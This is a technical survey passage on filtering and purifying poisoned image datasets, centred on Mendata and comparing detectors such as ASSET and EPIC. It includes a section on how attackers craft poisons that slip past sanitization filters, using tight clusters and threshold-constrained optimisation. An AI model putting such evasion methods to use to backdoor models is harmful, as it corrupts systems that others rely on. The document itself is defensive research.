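When 5% of CIFAR-10 carried a visible square trigger and a false label, the 20% of pictures that LAVA scored worst included at least 80% of the poisons. With 50 feature-collision poisons, whose labels were correct, Just and colleagues had to discard 11,000 pictures to catch 80% of the poisons, or about 275 pictures for each one caught. This was still about 60% fewer than the best rival method needed. LAVA processes the whole dataset at once, which limits its use on large collections. *SAVA* (2024) describes a version that works in batches, handles millions of examples and scores them at least as well.

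*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) trains a detector network to respond differently to clean and poisoned pictures, using only 1,000 clean pictures without labels. Training alternates between two steps. The first makes the network's outputs on the clean pictures as even as possible across the classes. The second raises the network's loss on suspicious pictures from the training data. Clean pictures in the training data resemble those in the clean set, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Nothing offsets the increase for poisoned pictures, so they end up with a high loss.

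If poisons are rare, raising the loss on a whole batch mostly affects clean pictures. ASSET therefore uses a second, smaller network to pick out the most suspicious pictures in each batch, and raises the loss only on those. To set the final threshold, the curator sets aside the half of the data with the highest losses, fits a bell curve to the remaining losses, and flags every picture whose loss would be extremely improbable under that curve. This works only if fewer than half the pictures are poisoned, but the curator doesn't need to know how many are.

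Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, Pan and colleagues' method, ASSET, caught 95.8% of the poisons on average and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the clean pictures. The attacks' success rate fell from 94% to under 3%, with no loss of accuracy. The Narcissus attack used only 25 altered pictures here, and ASSET found 23 of them, while the best of seven rival methods found three. ASSET did worst against a backdoor that slightly warps each picture, where it found 91% of the poisons but also discarded 8% of the clean data.

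Sleeper Agent was among the seven attacks, and ASSET's figures imply that about 17 of the attack's 500 poisons remained in a filtered training set of about 49,300 pictures. As a reference set, those pictures would have a precision of 99.97% and a recall of 99.6%, leaving almost nothing for purification to do, as with Yang and colleagues' detector. But Pan and colleagues' main tests don't cover attacks on a single image, and ASSET needs trusted examples, which a curator may not have.

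Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that poisons can be found. The lowest possible error for a detector telling two distributions apart is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the distributions never produce the same picture. They argue that altered pictures don't occur naturally, so a perfect detector must exist. This is true but weak, because it would apply equally to pictures that differ from natural ones by a single pixel value, and it doesn't show that anyone could find the detector from 1,000 examples.

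### Filters that need no clean set

A filter without trusted examples has to rely on an assumption about how models learn poisons. One method, ABL, assumes that a network learns a backdoor faster than the real task, because the link between a fixed trigger and a label is so simple. The poisons would then have the lowest losses early in training. In the comparison by Pan and colleagues, ABL caught 93% of the poisons when the trigger was a pattern blended into the whole picture, but 28% for the warping attack and none for Narcissus. The Narcissus trigger resembles real features of the target class, and a network doesn't learn it unusually early.

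Spectral filtering assumes instead that poisons shift a trained network's feature vectors in the same direction. It caught nearly all the blended poisons and 88% of those from Sleeper Agent, but none from Narcissus or from an attack that gives every picture a different trigger.

A method called EPIC looks for poisons during training. It repeatedly drops examples whose gradients are unlike those of any others, on the assumption that effective poisons are isolated in this way. Its designers reported that it stopped all 20 targeted attacks in a setting similar to the one Huang and colleagues used, but when Huang's group ran it, five of 20 attacks succeeded and accuracy was 88.4%. The trainer has to run EPIC, so it doesn't help a curator who sells the data.

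### Poisons built to pass a filter

Most of the attacks behind these results were designed without the filter in mind. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to evade five common filters. The filters respectively remove points that are far from the centre of their class, far from that centre along the line between the two classes, poorly fitted by a trained model, outside the main directions of variation in the data, or far from their nearest neighbours. Older attacks failed against these filters, but the new ones got past all five. With 3% added poison, they raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

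Attackers have evaded filters in two ways. When a filter is sensitive to a few points, the attacker can place poisoned points close together. For example, a filter that measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour will accept any tight cluster of six points, however far it is from the real data. Other filters depend on broad averages, which a few poisoned points barely move. For these, the attacker adds the filter's threshold to the optimisation as a constraint, so that it searches only among points that would pass.

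That search is again a bilevel problem. One shortcut Koh and colleagues found is to choose the bad model first. The attacker looks for weights that make many errors on test data but fit the training data well, then computes poisons that would lead training to those weights. The poisons can have low loss under the resulting model, so discarding high-loss points doesn't remove them.

The experiments differ from the image attacks considered here. The classifiers were linear, and the attacker aimed to increase errors in general. The attacker also knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, and could add new points with chosen labels. The clustering trick would be less effective against k-NN(κ), because 500 poisons can fill at most a tenth of a list of 5,000 neighbours. But a clean-label poisoner may not need it, because gradient-matching poisons passed k-NN(κ) without being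 designed to. Just and colleagues accept that LAVA may be vulnerable to existing poisons that exploit similarity to clean data.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which introduced EPIC, identifies the filters' shared weakness as the assumption that poisons lie far from clean data, and instead changes how the model is trained. Zeng and colleagues defend filtering, arguing that a poison must differ from clean data in some way to have any effect, and that a filter that selects only 1,000 pictures is hard to infiltrate because a poison must outscore nearly all the clean ones.

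They tested this with two adaptive attacks on Meta-Sift. In one, the contributor changed the poisons further so that a model trained on clean data would predict them well. In the other, the contributor trained copies of Meta-Sift and adjusted the poisons until those copies scored them highly. Neither attack got any poisons into the selected 1,000.

The second result is less reassuring than it seems, because the contributor optimised against copies trained on the old version of the data, and the curator then trained new ones on the altered version. A more persistent contributor would repeat the process or optimise against many retrained copies at once, much as Geiping and colleagues allowed for cropping and produced poisons that survived it. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether such an attack is practical. If the curator photographed the reference set independently, a contributor cannot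 get a poison into it, however well they know the filter.

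## Perturbing untrusted data until it matches the reference set

In one of the CIFAR-10 tests by Huang and colleagues, the reference set holds 4,950 clean pictures, and the other 45,050 pictures are untrusted, including all 500 poisoned ones. Their method, Mendata, changes pixels in untrusted pictures, both clean and poisoned, to bring them closer to the reference set, without trying to identify the poisoned ones.

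### What Mendata minimises

Mendata compares the two sets by their feature vectors. Huang and colleagues chose features over raw pixels because features are more likely to be related to the hidden property.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the untrusted pictures, δⱼ the change to picture j and f the feature extractor. Mendata looks for the changes that

minimise W(P, R) + λ Σⱼ ‖δⱼ‖²

P is the distribution of the changed pictures' feature vectors f(xⱼ + δⱼ), with every picture weighted equally, and R is the same distribution for the reference pictures. W is the Wasserstein distance between them. ‖δⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel changes in picture j, and λ sets how much this sum counts. Every value in xⱼ + δⱼ must stay between 0 (the darkest a pixel can be) and 1 (the brightest).

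Reducing the distance serves the property goal, and keeping the changes small serves the utility goal. The contributor had to keep every pixel change within ε, but the curator can make any change that leaves a valid picture, though larger changes incur a larger penalty. The formula doesn't refer to triggers, targets or marks, so it meets the generality goal.

### The distance

LAVA, the scoring method described earlier, uses a Wasserstein distance that takes labels into account. Mendata's version uses features alone:

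W(P, R) = the minimum over γ of the average of ‖v − v′‖, for pairs (v, v′) drawn from γ

Here γ is a plan that assigns untrusted feature vectors v to reference vectors v′. A plan may split a point between several destinations, but it must account for all the mass in both distributions. W is the smallest average distance moved under any such plan.

Suppose each picture had a single number as its feature. Let the reference features be 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the untrusted features 0, 1, 2 and 7. The plan with the smallest average distance leaves 0, 1 and 2 in place and moves 7 to 3. The distances are 0, 0, 0 and 4, so W = 4/4 = 1. Moving 7 to 0 and the other three up by one would give an average distance of 10/4 = 2.5.

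The Wasserstein distance remains useful when two sets have no points in common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the simplest case, in which all of one distribution is at 0 and all of the other is at t. The Wasserstein distance is t, so it shrinks steadily as the points approach each other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the KL divergence used in Friendly Noise, stays at its maximum until the points meet. Two sets of different photographs will hardly ever share a feature vector, so a curator couldn't use a measure of that kind to decide which way to move any point.

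### Replacing the plan with a critic

Finding the cheapest plan for tens of thousands of pictures is a large calculation, and the curator would have to repeat it each time the pictures changed. Huang and colleagues use an equivalent form of the distance, known as its dual:

W(P, R) = the maximum over h of (average of h over P − average of h over R)

The function h gives each feature vector a score. It must be 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output changes no faster than its input:

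|h(v) − h(v′)| ≤ ‖v − v′‖ for every v and v′

Without this condition, anyone could make the gap between the averages as large as they liked by scaling up the scores. The condition keeps the gap from exceeding the distance. For any pair of points that a plan matches, the two scores differ by at most the distance between the points, so the average scores differ by at most the average distance moved. This holds for every plan, including the one with the smallest average distance moved, which defines the distance. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the best h reaches this limit exactly.

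In the example, h(v) = max(0, v − 3) is such a function. It gives all four reference features a score of 0, and gives the untrusted features scores of 0, 0, 0 and 4. The average scores are 0 and 1, so the gap is 1, the same as the distance. The function's slope is never more than 1, and no permitted function gives a larger gap.

A good h also indicates how to change the untrusted data. It is high where there are too many untrusted points and low where there are too few, so moving an untrusted point to where h is lower brings the sets closer. Mendata uses a small two-layer neural network, called a critic, as h and trains it to make the gap as large as possible. The idea comes from Wasserstein GANs, which train one network to produce pictures and another to compare them with real ones. Mendata has no picture-producing network and adjusts the pixel changes directly.

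With the critic in place, the problem becomes

minimise over δ, maximise over h: (average score of changed pictures) − (average score of reference pictures) + λ Σⱼ ‖δⱼ‖²

The critic looks for differences between the sets while the pixel changes try to remove them.

### Keeping the critic's slope in check

Ordinary training doesn't produce 1-Lipschitz networks. The original Wasserstein GAN kept every weight in the critic within a narrow range, but Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that this made critics far too simple and their training unstable. They proposed a gradient penalty instead, which Mendata also uses.

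The penalty works on pairs. The algorithm takes one untrusted vector and one reference vector, picks a random point v on the straight line between them, and measures the critic's slope there, ‖∇h(v)‖. It then charges the critic

ν (‖∇h(v)‖ − 1)²

averaged over the pairs in a batch, with ν = 10, the value that Gulrajani and colleagues recommended. A slope below 1 costs as much as one the same amount above it. Their reason was that the best critic has a slope of exactly 1 along the line between two points that the cheapest plan matches, provided the two are in different places. But nobody knows the cheapest plan, so the algorithm pairs points at random. *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) points out that the result need not estimate the Wasserstein distance for that reason.

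In the example, the critic max(0, v − 3) incurs a penalty because it is flat below 3. The line h(v) = v incurs none. Its average is 2.5 over the untrusted features and 1.5 over the reference features, so it also reaches the maximum gap of 1. Training would therefore favor the line. It would even make the line slightly too steep, because the penalty discourages extra slope but doesn't rule it out. At ν = 10, the best straight line has a slope of 1.05 and gives a distance of 1.05.

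That preference would cause trouble if the curator moved every picture. The line slopes upward everywhere, so moving each point one unit downhill changes the untrusted features to −1, 0, 1 and 6. This displaces the three points that already matched and raises the distance from 1 to 1.5, even though the critic is perfect. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, note that the correct direction of movement may not be well defined when the distributions are finite sets of points, as they are here.

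Mendata avoids the problem in this example because it moves only the pictures with the highest scores, and both critics give the point at 7 the highest score. Huang and colleagues introduced the restriction to keep the data useful, but it also guards against moving points that don't need to move when the critic slopes there.

### The algorithm

Mendata starts with no changes to any picture and a critic with random weights. It then proceeds as follows:

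1. **Train the critic.** The algorithm draws 256 untrusted pictures, with their current changes, and 256 reference pictures. It adjusts the critic's weights to increase the gap between the average scores, less the gradient penalty. It repeats this with new batches and regularly computes the gap over all the data. Training stops when the latest value differs by less than 1% from the average of the last five.
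2. **Choose the pictures to move.** The algorithm scores every untrusted picture and selects the fraction ρ with the highest scores.
3. **Move them.** For each selected picture, it works out how the score would change with every pixel and takes one step in the direction that lowers the score. The critic and the feature extractor stay fixed during this step. Values that leave the valid range go back to its edge.
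4. **Repeat.** The algorithm returns to the critic, which now has to find whatever differences remain. It stops after 30 rounds, or earlier if each of the last five rounds gave a larger objective value than the lowest so far.
5. **Amplify the changes.** It multiplies every picture's total change by β = 2 and again brings any invalid values back into range.

The published pseudocode adds the gradient penalty to the gap, but the critic is meant to maximise the gap, so a reimplementation has to subtract the penalty. Gulrajani and colleagues could add theirs because they minimised the negative of the gap.

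The movement in step 3 is

δⱼ ← δⱼ − l ∇h(f(xⱼ + δⱼ))

where the gradient is taken with respect to the pixels and l is the step size. A step size of 2 doesn't mean that pixels change by 2. The actual change also depends on how strongly the extractor responds to each pixel, and pixels it barely responds to barely change.

The settings varied somewhat between datasets:

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
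|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden property under test | Planted error, backdoor | Tracing mark | All three |
| Share moved per round, ρ | 5% | 5% | 10% (5% for tracing marks) |
| Step size for pixels, l | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Critic updates between checks of the gap | 20 | 1 | 1 (both uses) |

In every experiment, the critic's learning rate was 0.001 and the feature extractor was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Many of the attacks described earlier also used this 18-layer network design. In the tests on tracing marks, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds.

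These settings limit how much Mendata can change the data. With 45,050 untrusted pictures and ρ = 5%, it perturbs about 2,250 pictures a round. Over 30 rounds, that makes at most 67,500 perturbations, or about 1.5 per picture on average. Some pictures may be perturbed many times and others never, and a poisoned picture that never reaches the top 5% goes into training unchanged.

Most of the pictures that Mendata alters are clean. Even if all 500 poisons were among the 2,250 selected, the other 1,750 would be clean. Mendata can tolerate such mistakes because it alters these pictures slightly and keeps them.

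The critic gives high scores where there is an excess of untrusted points, which can occur anywhere, so Huang and colleagues are not quite right to describe the selected pictures as those far from the centre of the reference data. If the reference features were 0, 0, 10 and 10 and the untrusted ones 0, 5, 5 and 10, an optimal critic would peak at 5, the centre of the reference data. This is an advantage over a filter that detects only outliers, because a poison can lie between two classes without being far from the middle of the data.

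### Why doubling the changes can help or harm

Mendata first searches for changes that make the two sets match, then doubles them all in its last step. The one-dimensional example shows when doubling works.

Suppose the curator can change the features directly, moves only the highest-scoring point each round, and takes steps of length 1. The point at 7 moves to 6 and then to 5. The steps are equal because a good critic has a slope of about 1 wherever the point is, so the slope gives the direction to move but not the remaining distance.

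If the rounds end with the point at 5, the distance has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The total change is −2, and doubling it to −4 puts the point at 3, which matches the reference set perfectly.

If the rounds continue until the point reaches 3, the distance is 0 and the total change is −4. Doubling that change to −8 moves the point to −1. The untrusted features are then −1, 0, 1 and 2, and each has to move by 1 to match the reference set, so the distance returns to its starting value of 1.

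So a β of 2 is right when the search stops halfway. The algorithm doesn't check that it has, and it doesn't use the critic after the doubling. Doubling the pixel changes also doesn't exactly double the movement of the feature vector, because a neural network's output isn't proportional to its input. If the change is large, the vector may end up somewhere quite different.

The idea of amplification comes from *Face-Off* (Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues, 2020), which describes a tool that alters photographs so that face-recognition services misidentify the people in them. The tool has no access to the internals of commercial services, so it computes an alteration against its own networks and multiplies it by a constant greater than 1. Amplification made the alteration more likely to work on other networks, and the tool fooled services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

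Mendata faces a similar problem, since the curator computes the changes with one network and the trainer trains another. A change that barely works on the curator's network may be too weak for the trainer's. But going too far affects the two methods differently. Face-Off pushes a photograph away from its owner's other photographs, so going too far makes the picture look worse but doesn't weaken the disguise. Mendata pushes pictures towards a reference set and, as the example shows, can push them past it. All the reported experiments use β = 2, so they don't show how much the doubling contributes.

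### Early stopping in place of a penalty on change

The formula balances the distance against the size of the changes. In the experiments, however, Huang and colleagues set λ to 0, which removes the size of the changes from the formula. They relied on stopping early to keep the changes small and save computation.

The two approaches can give the same result. In the example, if the point at 7 moves down by s, the objective is (4 − s)/4 + λs². With λ = 1/16, this is lowest at s = 2, so minimizing the full formula moves the point to 5. Two steps of length 1 with no penalty also move it to 5.

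But with λ at 0, the exact solution to the formula would remove most of the variety in the data, at least as measured by the extractor's features. The distance reaches 0 only if every untrusted feature vector coincides with a reference vector. With 45,050 untrusted pictures and 4,950 reference pictures, about nine untrusted vectors would coincide with each reference vector. The trainer would be little better off than with the reference set alone.

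Even a perfectly clean set of pictures wouldn't have a distance of 0 from the reference set, because the two contain different pictures. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) found that batches of cluster centres, which are blurry averages of many images, were closer to the data than small batches of real images were. They measured distance between pixels, so the result may be weaker for features, but it's a reason not to treat a lower distance as proof of better data.

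Early stopping is therefore an essential part of Mendata as tested. It takes up to 30 rounds of small steps towards the reference set, then doubles them. The number of rounds, the step size and ρ together play the role that λ has in the formula. A curator with a different dataset can't get the right values from the formula. Huang and colleagues used a step size five times larger for TinyImageNet.

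Restoring λ wouldn't make the algorithm match the formula exactly either. In the formula, the distance is an average over all the pictures while the penalty is a sum, so moving one picture among 45,050 hardly affects the distance but adds its full penalty. The algorithm instead weighs each picture's own score against the size of its change, and doesn't square that size. Anyone using λ would have to tune it for the algorithm, and the same value would have a different effect in the formula.

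### How well the critic measures the distance

The dual gives the exact distance only if the maximum is taken over all 1-Lipschitz functions. Mendata searches only among two-layer networks, keeps their slopes near 1 with a soft penalty, and stops training when the gap levels off. Each of these choices makes the computed distance less exact.

Stanczuk and colleagues tested how inaccurate a critic's distance estimate can be. They calculated that the exact distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images was 41.21, then trained critics with a gradient penalty for 300,000 updates. After correcting for slopes above 1, the estimates were about a tenth of the true distance. None of the network designs, batch sizes or penalty strengths they tried gave an estimate close to it. These critics worked on pixels, whereas Mendata's works on feature vectors, which may be easier, but is also much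 smaller.

A critic that estimates the distance poorly can still be useful, because the pictures move according to its slope. Korotin and colleagues tested the slope and the distance estimate separately. They built pairs of image distributions from known 1-Lipschitz functions, so they knew the exact distance and the correct direction of movement at every point. None of the common kinds of critic measured the distance accurately in high dimensions, but many approximated the direction reasonably well.

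That is reassuring for step 3 of the algorithm, but Mendata also uses the critic's scores to rank the pictures, and in the poisoning tests it may stop according to the estimated distance. A critic that was always wrong by the same factor would do no harm, because the ranking and the comparisons between rounds would stay the same. A critic that was ten times too low in one round and five times too low in the next could make the process stop at the wrong time. The limit of 30 rounds at least keeps it from running indefinitely.

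The other source of error is the number of reference pictures. Even a perfect critic would compare the untrusted set with a few thousand pictures and not with clean data in general. As Genans and Wintenberger (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport*, explain, the error from using n samples typically shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/d)

where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways in which one example can differ from another. This is usually far smaller than the number of pixels. For CIFAR-10, Stanczuk and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20.

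With d = 20, doubling the reference set reduces the error by only 3%, and halving the error takes about a million times as many pictures. Stanczuk and colleagues illustrated this by drawing two random samples of 10,000 points each from the same 20-dimensional bell curve. The samples still appeared to be far apart. They estimated that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ points.

This makes it hard to see how the poisons could stand out. Only 1.1% of the untrusted pictures are poisoned, so a batch of 256 contains about three of them. If every poison's feature vector were ten units out of place, the distance would rise by only about 0.11. Random differences between two clean sets could easily be larger, and the critic cannot separate them from differences caused by tampering.

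The rate n^(−1/d) describes how hard it is to get every detail right, which Mendata may not need to do. Genans and Wintenberger note that data can behave as if it had fewer dimensions when a rough answer is enough. A two-layer critic is also too simple to fit each reference picture closely, so it should respond mainly to broad differences, which take fewer pictures to establish. Huang and colleagues argue that even 123 reference pictures per class are enough, and their tests at that size give some support. But a critic that detects only broad differences will miss a poison that causes only a fine one.

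Genans and Wintenberger show that the average distance from new clean samples to their nearest neighbours in a set estimates the smallest error possible with that set. Computing this average requires no critic or transport plan, and a curator with trusted pictures to spare could use it to estimate roughly how much of the measured distance comes from having too few reference pictures. Moving the untrusted pictures to remove that part of the distance would only make them imitate chance features of the reference set.

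### What the matching leaves out

The critic receives a picture's features but not its label, so Mendata can miss altered features that no longer match a correct label. Suppose that in a clean set, cats have the features 0 and 1 and dogs have 2 and 3. If an altered dog had the feature 1 and an altered cat the feature 2, the untrusted set would still have the features 0, 1, 2 and 3. The distance would be 0, and Mendata would change nothing.

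Real poisons needn't come in such pairs. In the feature-collision attack of Shafahi and colleagues, for example, an altered dog has a vector close to the fish, so it adds one point to a region already full of ordinary fish. It would stand out clearly among the other dogs, but in the combined data it makes that region only very slightly denser.

The curator has the labels and could match each class separately. This would reveal the dog picture in the fish class, but each critic would have only a tenth as many reference pictures on CIFAR-10, and a contaminated reference set would do more damage. In the TinyImageNet test of k-NN(κ), roughly nine in ten reference pictures for the attacked class were poisons. Matching that class on its own would pull its clean pictures towards the poisoned ones. When all the classes are matched together, those poisons make up under 2% of the reference set.

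Because the method ignores labels, the two sets also need similar proportions of each class. Suppose cats have the feature 0 and dogs 10, and the reference set has two of each while the untrusted set has one cat and three dogs. The distance is 2.5 even though nobody has altered the data, and the only way to reduce it is to make a dog look more like a cat. Huang and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they either draw the reference pictures at random or take the same number from each class of a balanced dataset. A company that photographs its own reference set would have to match the proportions itself.

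The feature extractor sets a more basic limit. The critic scores f(x), so two pictures with the same feature vector get the same score even if their pixels differ. If an alteration affects the trainer's network but not the curator's extractor, it won't cause Mendata to select the picture or produce a gradient towards removing the alteration. Mendata might still disturb the alteration by accident while correcting something else.

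Mendata could also fail in the opposite way. Like a feature-collision attack, it changes pixels to move feature vectors, so it may return a poisoned image's vector to the clean ones in its own extractor while the poison still works on other networks that the curator never examined.

How serious this is depends on how similar the two networks are. In the reported experiments, the curator's extractor and the trainer's classifier were both ResNet-18 networks. Their weights differed, because the extractor had learned from ImageNet and the classifier started from scratch on the purified data, so Mendata's changes still had to carry over from one network to the other. But a curator who sells data may have customers who use very different designs, and poisons themselves often fail to carry over to another design. The curator could reduce this risk by matching the features of several extractors at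 once, as attackers do when they make poisons on a mixture of networks, but this would require more computation and probably larger changes to the pictures.

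## What the poisoning experiments show

Huang and colleagues tested Mendata in December 2023 against two clean-label attacks, both of which use gradient matching. One was a targeted attack on a single test image, and the other was the Sleeper Agent backdoor, whose trigger is a small patch. They ran each attack on CIFAR-10 and on 50 classes of TinyImageNet, which has larger images but only 500 training examples per class.

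The experiments used 20 poisoned training sets per attack and dataset, each with a randomly drawn target. In each set, 1% of the training pictures were altered with ε = 16, all from the class whose label the attacker wanted the target to receive. An 18-layer network was then trained from scratch for 40 epochs.

Without purification, the targeted attack succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on CIFAR-10 and 18 of 20 on TinyImageNet. The backdoor worked on 89% of patched images in CIFAR-10 and 81% in TinyImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary test images was about 92% for CIFAR-10 and 61% for TinyImageNet.

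### Comparing defences at equal accuracy

Stronger purification lowers accuracy, so attack success alone isn't enough to judge which of two purifiers is better. Huang and colleagues therefore adjusted two other purifiers to match Mendata's accuracy as closely as possible before comparing attack success. For random Gaussian noise, they adjusted the standard deviation. For Friendly Noise, which they used without its extra random component, they adjusted the limit on the change to each pixel. Like Mendata, both methods altered the untrusted pictures but not the reference set.

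On CIFAR-10, the noise methods were usually about a percentage point less accurate than Mendata, probably because Huang and colleagues tried no noise level below 16. Weaker noise would have matched Mendata's accuracy more closely but presumably stopped fewer attacks, so the limit, if anything, makes the noise methods look more protective than they are.

To control the quality of the reference set, Huang and colleagues simulated a filter by drawing clean and poisoned images at random in the proportions they wanted. The table shows part of the results, with each cell listing the values for Mendata, random noise and Friendly Noise, in that order. It reports targeted attacks as the number of successes out of 20, and backdoor attacks as the percentage of patched images that got the attacker's label.

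| Recall | Precision | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, backdoor | TinyImageNet, targeted | TinyImageNet, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.991 | 2 / 5 / 2 | 7.5 / 35.7 / 31.6 | 3 / 16 / 15 | 12.2 / 68.9 / 67.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0 / 3 / 2 | 5.0 / 32.6 / 29.7 | 1 / 15 / 17 | 4.7 / 67.1 / 69.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 / 4 / 2 | 2.8 / 35.8 / 37.2 | 1 / 16 / 15 | 3.9 / 65.7 / 67.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.991 | 7 / 4 / 3 | 31.9 / 40.8 / 39.3 | 12 / 17 / 16 | 26.4 / 71.5 / 74.8 |
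| 0.3 | 0.998 | 1 / 2 / 4 | 5.7 / 42.0 / 38.8 | 4 / 17 / 17 | 6.6 / 73.4 / 70.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 / 5 / 4 | 2.6 / 40.5 / 41.3 | 0 / 17 / 17 | 3.5 / 74.6 / 71.2 |

Mendata's best-known result, in the third row, used a perfectly clean tenth of CIFAR-10 as the reference set. None of the 20 targeted attacks succeeded, and the backdoor worked on 2.8% of patched images. Accuracy was about 91%, roughly half a percentage point lower than without purification.

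The difference is much larger on TinyImageNet. At a recall of 0.1, 15 to 17 of the 20 targeted attacks still worked with noise, compared with one to three with Mendata, depending on precision. Test accuracy was about 59% with all three methods.

Mendata did worse in the rows with a precision of 0.991. At a recall of 0.3, where the larger reference set contains more poisons, it stopped fewer targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 than either kind of noise. Across the six CIFAR-10 settings that Huang and colleagues ran with a recall of 0.2 or 0.3 and a precision of 0.995 or less, 34 of 120 attacks succeeded against Mendata, compared with 18 against random noise and 21 against Friendly Noise. In the six settings with a precision of 0.998 or more, the counts were 2, 20 and 16.

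Part of the reason may be that Mendata kept about a percentage point more accuracy. The poisons left unaltered in its reference set can't be the whole explanation, since the noise methods left just as many in theirs. A contaminated reference set probably also makes the remaining poisons look more normal, so Mendata changes them less.

Huang and colleagues write that Mendata had the lowest attack success at comparable accuracy "in most cases". For backdoors, attack success was lower with Mendata than with either kind of noise in every setting with a simulated filter. For targeted attacks in their main CIFAR-10 comparison, Mendata did better than both kinds of noise in seven of 15 settings, tied for best in two and did worse than at least one kind in the other six.

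They also tried smaller reference sets on CIFAR-10. With about 1,240 clean pictures, no targeted attack succeeded and accuracy was 90.6%. The advantage over noise was small, though. One version of random noise didn't depend on the reference set, presumably because it was added to every picture. It let two attacks through with 90.2% accuracy, and the corresponding version of Friendly Noise let one through with 90.0%.

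### What 20 trials can show

A score of 0 out of 20 sounds like complete protection. But if an attack really succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in 20 independent trials is

(1 − p)²⁰

which is still 5% when p is about 0.14. By the usual 95% standard, 0 out of 20 therefore rules out only success rates above 14%.

Differences between two scores can also arise by chance. Two defences with the same true success rate would score at least as far apart as 2 out of 20 and 5 out of 20 about 40% of the time. With the clean tenth of CIFAR-10, the gap between Mendata's 0 and random noise's 4 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The gap on TinyImageNet, 1 against 16, is far too large to attribute to chance.

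Published error margins don't always help. The standard error of a success rate p measured in n trials is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error for 3 successes in 20 is 8 percentage points, but Liu and colleagues give 2.85 points for the same score in their main comparison of defences. Their margins there match p(1 − p)/√n instead of the correct formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), so the results look considerably more precise than they are.

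Combining settings gives stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues tested six perfectly clean reference sets on CIFAR-10, with recalls from 0.025 to 0.3. Over those 120 runs, one targeted attack succeeded against Mendata, 20 against random noise and 15 against Friendly Noise. Chance is a poor explanation for this difference. Because the runs reuse the same 20 poisoned datasets, they show that the result holds when the reference set changes, but are much weaker evidence of how Mendata would do on new targets.

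The backdoor figures come from only 20 independent poisoned datasets. Each figure looks more precise because it averages over many patched images, but all the images in one trial go through the same trained network. Results can vary a lot between datasets. For a different backdoor, Narcissus, *PUREVQ-GAN* reports an average success rate of 44% on undefended networks, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Huang and colleagues give no spread for their backdoor results, so an average of 2.8% could mean that the backdoor hardly ever worked, or that it worked on over half the patched images in one trial and on none in the other 19.

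### Reference sets chosen by a real filter

The simulated filter may have made Mendata's task easier for a reason unrelated to recognising poisons. It drew clean pictures at random from the whole dataset, and in TinyImageNet half of the attacked class was poisoned. That class therefore made up only about 1% of a perfectly clean reference set but, with a recall of 0.1, 2.1% of the untrusted set. The critic could have given high scores to pictures of that class, poisons included, simply because the class was more common in the untrusted set. On CIFAR-10 the imbalance was much smaller, with the attacked class making up 9.1% of the reference set and 10.1% of the untrusted set. Mendata wouldn't have this advantage if a curator built the reference set by photographing equal numbers of each class.

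The surplus can't account for all of Mendata's advantage. Mendata still did well on TinyImageNet with reference sets chosen by the nearest-neighbour filter k-NN(κ), which takes the same number of pictures from every class. Between zero and three of the 20 targeted attacks succeeded against Mendata, compared with seven to 14 against the noise methods. The backdoor worked on 2% to 7% of patched images after Mendata and on 29% to 56% after noise.

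On CIFAR-10, Mendata had no advantage against targeted attacks. With κ from 500 to 3,000, all three methods stopped all 20 attacks, and with κ = 4,000 each failed to stop three. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the filter, whose selections contained more poisons than random selections would. But the filter's selections also contained more poisons than random ones would on TinyImageNet, where Mendata clearly did better than noise.

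The accuracy matching offers a better explanation. Matching pictures to the 5,000 that k-NN(500) selected lowered Mendata's accuracy to 86.3%, compared with 91.4% when the reference set was a random clean tenth of almost the same size. The filter tends to select typical pictures, and pushing the rest of the data towards them probably removes useful variety. Since the noise methods only had to match 86.3%, they could use much stronger noise, which was enough to stop the attacks.

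The methods did differ in how well they stopped backdoors when the reference set was larger. With κ = 3,000, all three had an accuracy of 89% to 90%, but the backdoor worked on 5% of patched images after Mendata, 31% after random noise and 38% after Friendly Noise. With κ = 500 or 1,000, random noise did about as well as Mendata.

### Methods that change how the model trains

Huang and colleagues also compared Mendata with defences that the model trainer has to run. One was the full version of Friendly Noise, with Bernoulli noise. During training, the other three select which examples to treat as reliable.

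*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports experiments that removed different combinations of gradient-matching poisons. About 8% of the poisons (40 out of 500) were responsible for the attack's success when the network was trained from scratch, and the paper's defense, EPIC, is based on this finding. Each of these effective poisons starts from a different picture but ends up imitating the same target, so early in training their gradients resemble neither those of their own class nor one another's.

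To find them, EPIC first trains the network normally for a warm-up period. Every few epochs after that, it computes an approximate gradient for each training picture. In each class it chooses representative pictures (medoids) so that the other pictures' gradients are as close as possible to those of their nearest medoids. It then assigns every picture to its nearest medoid and drops any medoid that has no other pictures assigned to it.

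ASD, described by Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, divides the data into a clean pool and a polluted pool. The network learns from the clean pool with labels and from the polluted pool without them. The clean pool starts with ten trusted pictures per class and grows in three stages:

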